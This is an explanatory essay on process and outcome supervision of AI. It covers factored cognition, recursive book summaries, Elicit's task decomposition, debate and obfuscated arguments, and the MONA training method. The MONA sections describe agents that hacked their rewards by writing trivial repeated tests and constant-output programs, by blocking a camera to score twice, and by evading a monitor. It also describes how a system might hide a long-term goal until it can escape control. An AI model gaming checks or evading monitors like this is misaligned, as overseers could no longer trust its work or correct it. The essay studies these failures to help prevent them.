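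Ought's research programme kept the steps visible. It studied factored cognition, the general idea of breaking difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, but you can hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer comes back immediately. If each copy can do the same, there are 10,000 more helpers one level down. Ought wanted to find out which problems such a group could solve when no member understands the whole task.

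### Summarising a book from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a real task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), training GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to write the summary, about 50 times as long as one of the small summarising tasks that replaced it. GPT-3 couldn't take in a whole book, since its limit was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages.

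A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, using earlier summaries as context. It then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time at the lowest level, and repeated this until one summary remained. Labellers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of summaries written by the model. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning.

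This comes close to the process end of Ought's spectrum, because the model earned a separate reward for each summary, and a good summary of the book didn't raise the rewards for the passage summaries beneath it. Splitting the task also means that a reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can often trace it down through the levels to the original passage.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, after two labellers had read each book in full. On a scale from 1 to 7, over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Its average score was still well below that of human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

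Summaries of whole books also scored much lower than the summaries at any single stage. Labellers had judged each summary only against the text the model was given, so a higher-level summary could faithfully repeat a mistake from a passage summary and still get a good mark. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers go back to the book in such cases, but their models couldn't read enough text to make that work.

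The project shows that people can train a model on a task too long for them to judge directly. It doesn't show that splitting the task works better than end-to-end training, because the researchers considered that comparison infeasible. Today's models can read a novel in one go, which removes one reason for splitting it, but a labeller still needs 12 hours to read it.

### Finding and fixing the step that fails

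Reppert and colleagues turned task decomposition into a routine for developers. They were working on Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. One question was whether a medical trial had used a placebo, and if so what it was. Their method, iterated decomposition, went like this:

1. **Start with a trivial split.** One model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and another answered from the top paragraph. Elicit already worked this way.
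2. **Run it on papers with known answers.** Two contractors wrote an answer for each paper and an Ought worker settled on the final version, the "gold standard".
3. **Compare the results.** The simple split was right about whether there was a placebo 71% of the time, and described it correctly 25% of the time.
4. **Find the failing subtask.** The developers used ICE, a tool they had built to show the input and output of every model call. In all 14 trials that the system got wrong, there was a placebo and the ranking model had missed the clearest passage about it.
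5. **Refine that subtask and repeat.** The new version asked about every paragraph separately and then combined the answers.

The refined version also had a second way of deciding, which was to list the trial's groups of participants and check whether any was a placebo group, much as the developers did when they read a paper. This reasoning looked the most natural to the developers, but it contributed almost nothing to the system's success. Whenever the system found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it returned "unclear". The developers could see this in the record of steps.

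These are the results on held-out papers, in per cent correct:

| Task | Answers tested | Simple split | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| What were the groups in each trial? | 50 | 55 | 86 |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53 | 70 |
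| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

For the question about sticking to the treatment, diagnosing the errors showed the developers what to fix. The simple system got 64 answers wrong. In 51 of these, it had picked the wrong paragraph and so answered that the paper didn't mention the matter when it did. With perfect paragraph selection, the same answering model would have scored 77%. The developers therefore worked on selection first, which raised the score from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples to the answering prompt then raised it to 70%.

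The gains are large, but they are limited evidence about the effect of splitting a task into steps. The placebo descriptions were tested on only 20 cases, where the number correct rose from 5 to 13. A simple keyword search was right 94% of the time about whether there was a placebo, though only 10% of the time on the descriptions. The worked examples improved a step without dividing it further.

The comparison with an undivided system is also out of date. Reppert and colleagues put as much of each paper as possible into one prompt, and scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was. But the model they used could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer. They acknowledge that splitting the task helped mostly by making better use of long papers, and a model that can read the entire paper may need much less of that help.

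### What "process" and "supervision" can vary in

Reppert and colleagues end with a taxonomy in an appendix. Four of its dimensions describe the process and three describe the supervision:

| Dimension | What can vary | In their own project |
|---|---|---|
| Process: causality | whether the visible steps really produce the answer | the answering model works from the paragraphs that the selecting model picked |
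| Process: content | more context, outside tools, several lines of reasoning | mostly finding the right parts of a long paper |
| Process: designer | developer, user, model or a mixture | the developer, with a few choices by the model |
| Process: purpose | better answers, an ideal way of reasoning, easier supervision | a balance of these |
| Supervision: goal | improve the split, catch errors during a run, decide whether to trust the answer, or train the model | improve the split |
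| Supervision: supervisor | developer, user or model | the developer |
| Supervision: correct answer | known or unknown | always known |

In this kind of system, the answer depends on the written reasoning, whereas nobody can be sure that a model needed an ordinary reasoning trace to reach its answer. Reppert and colleagues suggest passing the written reasoning to a second model call without any other information that would let it solve the task, so the answer has to come through that reasoning. A person checking the text may still misjudge it, but they are checking something the system used.

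The last row of the table shows a gap between Ought's argument and its evidence. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted process supervision for questions whose answers nobody can look up. In the experiments, the developers always had the answers and used them to find which step needed work. That is a sensible way to build a tool, but it doesn't show whether the developers would have noticed the missed paragraphs or the useless second method if they had had to judge each step only by how reasonable it looked.

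### The pull towards end-to-end training

Ought concedes that developers can nearly always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end, which means starting with a sensible set of parts and letting training adjust them all to improve the final result. But Ought says this "messes with the meaning of the components". In the question-answering system, for example, the network that picks extracts might learn to pick whichever text makes the next network score well. Its output could stop making sense as a list of relevant extracts even as the final answers got better.

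Stuhlmüller and Byun knew that precedent counted against process supervision, since end-to-end training had replaced hand-designed structures in vision and language systems. They also noted that individual neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training tunes their weights to reduce a loss. Reppert and colleagues expected that without better tools, outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

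Stuhlmüller and Byun imagine a system that has to justify each change it makes to itself, with an evaluator that rejects any change that would blur the role of a part. One commenter on their post asked why a company would install such an evaluator when it is under pressure to improve the final measure, and thought economics might do more to keep the roles distinct. A maker of robot arms could train one network to go from camera image to movement, but it might save money by buying a general vision network and a general movement network that share a description of objects. The parts would then keep their meanings because many customers depend on them.

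Another commenter doubted that systems with readable parts are easier to make safe. Thousands of lines of human-written instructions can fail in ways nobody foresees, while knowing what a network was trained to achieve, and in what setting, may tell you a good deal about how it will behave. This is a fair objection to large decompositions, because someone may understand every part and still not know what the parts will do together.

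Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually do the splitting, diagnosis and repair themselves, in a way people could still follow. By 2026, agents were splitting long tasks on their own. But if developers reward an agent only when its finished program passes the tests, nothing in training requires its subtasks to be sensible, even if they look it, and the same is true of MuZero's networks. Some developers score the steps, as with the computer-using agents in PRO-CUA, but a single click is a much smaller unit than Ought had in mind, and another model does the checking.

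### Whether hard tasks divide

The narrow form depends on hard tasks having parts that someone can judge alone. Ought tested this on people in a 2018 relay experiment. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the code to someone who had never seen it. The programmers solved some problems this way, though less efficiently than one person working alone.

Ought (2020) then split up the judging of arguments about film reviews, so that each participant saw one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the arguments step by step did better and identified some of the invalid ones. This is encouraging, but an overseer of important decisions would need to catch far more of them.

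The book summaries show two ways that splitting a task can fail. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand". The chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. More context would fix that mistake. It is harder to fix summaries that miss a resentment built up through small details across a whole novel, because each detail is too minor to include in any chapter summary. Every chapter summary could be fair, and the book's main theme would still be missing.

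Answering each part of a question correctly doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, even when nothing gets lost. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Ofir Press and colleagues about questions that need several facts. When language models answered all the subquestions correctly, they still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Writing out the reasoning and asking follow-up questions each narrowed the gap. A checker therefore has to treat combining the answers as a separate step.

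Plenty of complicated work divides well, as production lines show. That is enough reason to use decomposition where it fits, but much weaker support for relying on it everywhere, since one important subtask that nobody can divide or judge may spoil the result.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Research on debate found a more troubling problem. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Like amplification, this breaks a hard question into smaller ones. Researchers hoped the judge would need to follow only one path down the tree of claims, because an honest debater would lead them to the flaw.

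In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people played the debaters, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody has publicly found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. At least one claim must be false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one was false could find the factors by repeatedly moving X to narrow the range. Finding them is believed to be far beyond any ordinary computer, so the honest debater can truthfully answer only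 that there is a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would fool a judge. Their physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, the debater looks for a subclaim that would support the false answer and has about an even chance of being true anyway. After many such choices, the false answer has a lot of plausible support, with at least one error buried in it. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

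An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one. It too may be long and fail if any step does, and the opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim for the right side to win, which is probably too much to ask.

This matters for task decomposition even without a debate. A person may reasonably approve every subtask they look at and still accept a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert often knows an answer through concepts and experience that don't translate into steps a layperson could check.

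Checking everything would avoid the problem, but it is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own computation may be short while the version people could follow is too long for the model to write down. Two works from 2025 still treat the problem as open. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes ways around it as an area of active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* names it as the main reason debate could fall short of a full check of the argument, and points to a new form of debate as a possible solution.

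Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) developed a new form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

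The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't reliably improve on, even if it never finds the flaw. With RSA-2048, it could express doubt about both claims, and a prover who doesn't know the factors would have no good way to show that either probability was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can counter a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation than the prover does. They corrected an error in an earlier version of their main theorem by changing the definition of a "stable" argument.

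An honest prover can count on winning only with a stable argument, meaning one that still works if the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supports a piece of code with many tests. The estimator may be uncertain about any one test, but together the tests make it likely that the code works. The method may reject a long proof that collapses if a single step is wrong, even when every step is right. The theorem doesn't show how many of the questions people want to ask have stable arguments for their answers.

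## Judging proposed actions without waiting for their results

Task decomposition is meant to let people follow how a system reaches its result. Another view of process supervision allows the system to think for hours in ways nobody can read, as long as training never rewards it for what its actions cause in the world.

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. A goal-directed agent picks the action it expects to lead to its goal, whereas an approval-directed agent predicts how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thinks best, even if it could find a stronger one. Christiano accepted this loss because he hoped that mistakes would do less damage. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will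 do careless work, but it has no separate goal that would give it a reason to hide the problem.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes training an AI system to propose plans that people will judge to be good ways of reaching a goal, rather than to reach the goal itself. Its reward depends on whether people find the plan sensible, and rarely or never on how the plan turns out. To get an undeserved reward, the system would have to mislead the person who reads the plan. With outcome rewards, it could also tamper with anything in the world that affects its score. Karnofsky calls these limited AI systems, which are less useful than a company's most capable models but also less dangerous. They might still be good enough to improve cybersecurity or help check other AI systems.

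### Think, propose, audit

After a long discussion with Karnofsky, Byrnes set out the training procedure roughly as follows:

1. The system thinks in isolation. It can consult a saved copy of the internet, but it can't send data out or talk to anyone.
2. It proposes one action in the outside world, such as an email to a named address or a command for a simple program to run on a server.
3. For a small share of proposals, people pause the run and assess how reasonable the action looks, without carrying it out.
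4. Developers update the model on that assessment, and the update covers only the thinking since the last action.
5. When there is no audit, the action can go ahead at once, and the system starts thinking about the next one.

The fourth step is the most important. Suppose a system trained to cut costs sends a supplier an email containing a false threat and gets a discount. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward everything that led to the discount, including the threat. Under this procedure, any reward for the email depends on how an auditor judged it before the supplier received it.

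Byrnes describes a gradual process in which a system does something slightly manipulative, nobody notices, and it gets a better result. Training reinforces the behaviour, and over time the system becomes bolder and better at concealing it. The procedure prevents this because each update covers only a period in which the system had no contact with the outside world. Byrnes agrees that it solves this particular problem, even though each proposal is the product of hidden thinking.

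Training still rewards proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes expects the system's explanations to become more elaborate over time, then manipulative, and even false where auditors can't check them. But a system that has learned to oversell its proposals seems much less dangerous than one that has learned to manipulate people into helping it escape. Karnofsky makes the same argument, and Byrnes tends to agree.

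### Two kinds of reward hacking

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into an algorithm at Google DeepMind and tested it. They start by dividing reward hacking into two kinds:

- **Single-step reward hacking** is one bad action that gets a high reward. For example, a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because people give higher ratings to answers they agree with.
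- **Multi-step reward hacking** is a bad strategy that gets a high total reward, where at least two of the steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. An agent might gain nothing by covering a security camera, and nothing by cheating in front of a working one, but gain a lot by doing the first and then the second.

The *MONA* paper predicts that multi-step hacking will be much harder to catch than single-step hacking, because early actions can undermine the checks on later ones and a long plan can lead into situations no human has experienced. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that a single action can do less damage, especially as developers can choose how large a step may be. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacking and leave single-step hacking to other methods.

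### What MONA maximises

The name is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. To see what that means, start with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the action at step *i*, it maximises the reward for that action plus the expected rewards for everything that follows:

ordinary objective = rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the end of the task

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term:

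myopic objective = rᵢ

An agent trained like this learns to do whatever pays immediately, which for many tasks is nothing useful. MONA therefore adds a second term:

MONA objective = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A MONA agent can therefore learn to take actions that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they might. In practice, one judge can give a single score that covers both terms.

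Suppose that a model writes some tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. A judge scores the tests for correctness. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

| Tests it writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct but trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

If γ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals and favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, it compares only the rewards for the tests, which are equal. It therefore doesn't favour trivial tests, even though the judge hasn't noticed that they are worthless. But it doesn't favour thorough tests either, so with this judge MONA leaves the model's existing habits unchanged.

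Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this, using a definition from earlier work on incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could do better on its objective by controlling that thing directly. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval (Theorem 3.1). This is because, in a diagram of what affects what, no path runs from the MONA agent's current action through a later state to anything that counts towards that action's score.

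The theorem also makes clear that MONA doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that a useless action will turn out well. And the theorem is about the objective used in training, so we can't infer from it what goals the trained model will have.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the output a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test for validity and correctness, but did not score how much of the problem the tests covered.

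The model then wrote the program. Its reward for this step was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This reward counted ten times as much as the one for the tests. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the writing of the tests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

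They also told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Without this instruction, it was so good at such problems that training couldn't improve it. They believe the instruction subtly affected what the model tried during training.

Each problem came with between ten and twenty reliable tests that the model never saw. The ordinary agents earned more reward in training than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on these hidden tests. The difference developed gradually:

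- After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem was to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.
- After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as the input. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.
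- Later still, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

The MONA agents also tried multi-step hacks during training, so they could have learned them. They didn't, because training never credited the test-writing step with the extra reward for a program that easily passed those tests.

### Blocking the camera

The other main experiment used a simple computer game so that the researchers could study longer plans. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid and can push two boxes into a hole in one corner, but the designers want only one box in the hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first box too, for almost twice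 the points.

To simulate the overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for an agent that gains a point for the first box and loses one for the second. They based the approval for each action on how well that ideal agent would do from there, and added random noise to imitate an overseer's mistakes. They then trained agents to optimise over different numbers of moves, from one, which is MONA, to the whole game.

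The agent didn't learn to block the camera with a horizon of one move, but it did so more often as the horizon got longer. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer training horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

They obtained these results by exact calculation, and then repeated the comparison with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released, in per cent:

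| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one starting from scratch. This is evidence that MONA removes the incentive to hack, and doesn't just keep agents from ever trying it.

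Still, the camera experiment makes the task much easier for MONA, since the approval comes from a rule that already defines the right behaviour. The test-writing experiment is more convincing because MONA worked even though its judge had an obvious blind spot. In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to evade a monitor, but MONA did not.

### Rewarding steps was not enough

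The ordinary agents in the test-writing experiment received feedback on each step, because the judge scored their tests before the program existed. This is close to process supervision as Lightman and colleagues use the term, yet the agents still learned a multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so it favours a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward. An agent can achieve both by cheating in ways the judge of the steps doesn't notice. They warn that step rewards may then make a bad process harder to detect.

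So developers have two separate choices to make:

| | Later rewards count towards earlier steps | Later rewards don't count towards earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the result gets feedback** | ordinary outcome supervision | only the last step learns anything |
| **Every step gets feedback** | the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments | MONA |

In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether MONA only meant using process feedback instead of outcome feedback. Shah, the paper's senior author, answered that it also means not propagating rewards backwards in time. A developer can do either without the other, and the paper is mainly about not propagating rewards backwards.

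Byrnes joined the same discussion, puzzled that the paper treated process supervision as different from MONA when MONA seemed identical to Karnofsky's process supervision. He suggested that the two well-known mathematics studies, by Uesato and colleagues and by Lightman and colleagues, covered both a pure version and a hybrid in which rewards still flow back, with a focus on capabilities, while MONA was the pure version, studied for safety. Shah said this was basically right and confirmed that MONA was the idea in Byrnes's post. Shah had got the idea from Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, who led the 2022 study of school word problems.

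MONA is therefore process supervision in Karnofsky's sense, though a developer can label every step of a solution without using MONA. It overlaps with the narrow form of process supervision because an overseer has to be able to judge each proposed action, but the overseer doesn't need to understand how the system arrived at the proposal.

### Where approval can come from

Under MONA, approval must not depend on what an action actually led to. This rules out step labels that a program works out from later results. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

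| How the overseer decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can't use actions whose value the overseer doesn't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
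| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulation or for real, and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack by accident |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and uses the reward | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. They also tested something like the fourth, in which a frozen model finished the task after each action and the resulting score served as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence what the frozen model would do, and multi-step hacking returned. A developer could easily make this mistake, because using another model to estimate an action's value looks like a sensible way to save human effort.

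Shah would allow a small exception for agents that operate a computer. The overseer could see the screen immediately after a click, which seems safe and would prevent many silly errors.

The camera experiment left open whether MONA would work with approval learned from examples. Heath tried this in the same game with two classifiers. One predicted how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, the other how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

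This tells us little about whether learned approval is safe. The longest runs had 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. With more training, it might learn the task or the hack.

### What the method leaves unsolved

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step hacking. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote a program that listed the right answer for each test. MONA didn't stop this, but the penalty for long code discouraged it because such programs were long. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough that an overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do serious harm in a single step. Nobody knows how small that is for an AI system far more capable than people.

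Developers can also let training look a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more room for multi-step hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem where an agent that looks one step ahead gets the best possible score of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. For similar reasons, they can't prove that a short-sighted agent will never hack. It might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be in a position to complete the rest. They think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such plans.

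The experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce multi-step hacks, but not how often it does. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks to make hacking easy to observe, which they say took a lot of effort. They also tried a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

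In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA yet, because they thought developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and that monitoring was the better first response. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They compare training a system against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. Agents have become far more capable since then, which weakens the case for relying on detection.

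### What it would cost

Byrnes thinks that judging actions without waiting for their results would make very advanced AI far less capable, and might leave it unable to do anything significant. The argument starts from how strange such a system would be. Even an employee who doesn't care about a project still has to face the boss next week. Byrnes asks us to imagine a worker who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge the email by how sensible it looks. This worker wants every email to look right to the boss but doesn't care whether any of them works.

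Such a worker would depend entirely on the boss's judgement, and the boss may not know enough. Suppose an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That could be an excellent question, but an auditor would need to know a lot about the design to recognize it as one. For training to work, the auditor must also pick this proposal out from perhaps a million similar ones that wouldn't help. Byrnes fears that a good enough audit would mean redoing much of the project.

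Shah gives a partial answer with the example of an agent that books a table at a restaurant. The overseer may carelessly approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page, but they can see everything the agent has done so far. They should therefore approve going back, and are unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Developers can also use slow, expensive audits, because they need them only in training and only for a sample of actions. The agent can explain its proposals too, although Farquhar and colleagues admit that this makes single-step hacking more likely. These answers work well for restaurant bookings but are less convincing for the airplane, where the history may be too long to read and the explanation comes from a system trained to win approval.

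Byrnes also argues that an auditor can't tell what the system needs to learn. For example, the system might propose spending $225 on an official laser safety standard because it doesn't know how to calculate a legal limit. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure about this, but not whether the system is. Training will then favour requests for information that seem reasonable to the auditor over requests that would clear up the system's confusion. Much of any difficult project is finding things out, so this could be a serious handicap.

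The procedure itself partly answers this objection. The system can learn a lot without asking anyone by searching a saved copy of the internet while it thinks. If it buys a document it didn't need, the project loses $225 and continues. As Byrnes notes, a reliable way to read a model's internal states would answer the objection properly, but the procedure doesn't rely on one. The objection still applies to projects that depend on real-world experiments.

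Another objection is that auditors will reject good actions they don't understand. The standard example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move. But they point out that the rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands may score well either because it is brilliant or because it exploits the flaw, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues would give up the brilliant strategies to avoid the harmful ones, at least for systems far more capable than people.

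Farquhar and colleagues also reply more generally that judging is easier than doing. An overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to think of it or carry it out, so the agent can become more capable than the person who approves its actions. They support this with two theorems. If the approval for each action exactly matches the reward that the best possible behaviour would go on to earn, MONA finds the best behaviour. If it matches the reward that a particular expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as that expert and can do better, whereas perfect imitation could only equal the expert.

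The theorems assume that the approval is exact, which Byrnes doubts. The experiments offer some support, because the MONA agents' programs improved on the hidden tests even though the judge was a copy of the same model. But the researchers had told only the agent to program badly, so Farquhar and colleagues concede that the judge was stronger than the agent.

Judging work is clearly easier than doing it when there is a finished product to inspect, such as a program with good tests. MONA's overseer has a harder job because they must predict where unfinished work is heading. The obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's debates show that even experts can fail to find the flaw in a plausible argument. The reply is most persuasive in fields where experts already approve plans before anyone carries them out, as with the James Webb Space Telescope, and least persuasive for research where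 nobody can yet say which approach is promising.

### Goals that generalise wrongly

Even if every audit were accurate, the system could still learn a wrong goal that fits the rewards throughout training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes considers it a massive problem that approval-based training does little to address.

During its hours of private thinking, a system benefits from planning ahead, inventing new strategies and predicting how the audit will go, because these help it produce proposals that auditors like. Auditors care about the consequences of an action, so a system that also cares about consequences will tend to propose things they approve of. This is part of why training can strengthen long-term goals even though it rewards only the next proposal. Byrnes concedes that training would correct a system that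 gave up approval now to gain something later. But if a long-term goal and the auditors' approval favor the same proposals throughout training, there is nothing to correct. The two might first conflict when the system has a real chance to escape human control, and by then it would be too late to retrain it.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a limit of MONA, and credit Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, for earlier criticism of myopic training. An agent might think about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future self to pursuing them. Training gives it no incentive to do so, but the kind of agent that performs well might do it anyway.

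Byrnes quotes Karnofsky's answer that this failure seems "noticeably less likely" than one caused by rewarding a system for outcomes that nobody intended. Byrnes responds that this would only show outcome-based training to be even worse. That is still a good reason for a developer who has to choose between the two to prefer approval. Byrnes wants a plan that gives strong grounds to expect a system to be safe, and hopes to find one in methods that act directly on a system's motivations. Approval-based training doesn't seem to make those methods easier.

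These objections depend partly on the kind of AI people build. Byrnes has in mind systems that learn mainly through reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, and warns that the conclusions may not hold for language models. Byrnes is much less worried about a system that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, because it would probably make only the kinds of plans people make. Today's leading language models fall between these cases, since their training combines imitation with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

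## Whether next-token training counts as process supervision

Byrnes's comparison of imitation with reinforcement raises the question of what "process" means. When a model learns to predict human writing, every token supplies a training signal, including the tokens in the middle of an argument or a calculation. That is enough for process supervision on the broad reading, but not on the narrow one, because training can go ahead without anyone having understood or judged any of the steps.

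### A target at every position

Next-token training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of an existing text. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, each taken given everything before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2, given token 1) + log P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) defines the training objective as this sum, averaged over the training texts. Developers usually call the negative of this average the loss and train the model to minimize it.

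Suppose that the training text contains the sound solution to the pens problem, which begins 3 × 12 = 36. Treat each number or symbol as one token, and suppose that the model has already processed the question. With invented probabilities, the first line might look like this:

| Next token in the text | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−log) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| × | 0.80 | 0.22 |
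| 12 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| = | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Whole line | 0.21 | 1.54 |

The loss is close to zero at the equals sign, which the model had predicted with near certainty, and much higher at 36. There, training raises the model's score for 36 in proportion to 0.40, the amount by which the probability of 36 fell short of 1. It lowers the score of every other candidate in proportion to the probability the model had given that candidate. If the model had given 35 a probability of 0.20, that probability falls.

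The best argument for the broad reading is that next-token training gives each of the five tokens its own target and correction. Under GRPO with an answer key, all five would receive the same number, which would depend on the last line of the solution. Credit assignment is hardly a problem in next-token training, because the text already shows what should have come at each point.

### Imitating the working as well as the answer

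A text that includes reasoning therefore trains the reasoning, which is why Uesato and colleagues could count fine-tuning on worked solutions as process-based.

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, took the idea beyond language. The usual way to train an agent by imitation is behavioural cloning, where the agent learns to map each situation to the action an expert took:

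behavioural cloning loss = −log P(action, given the situation)

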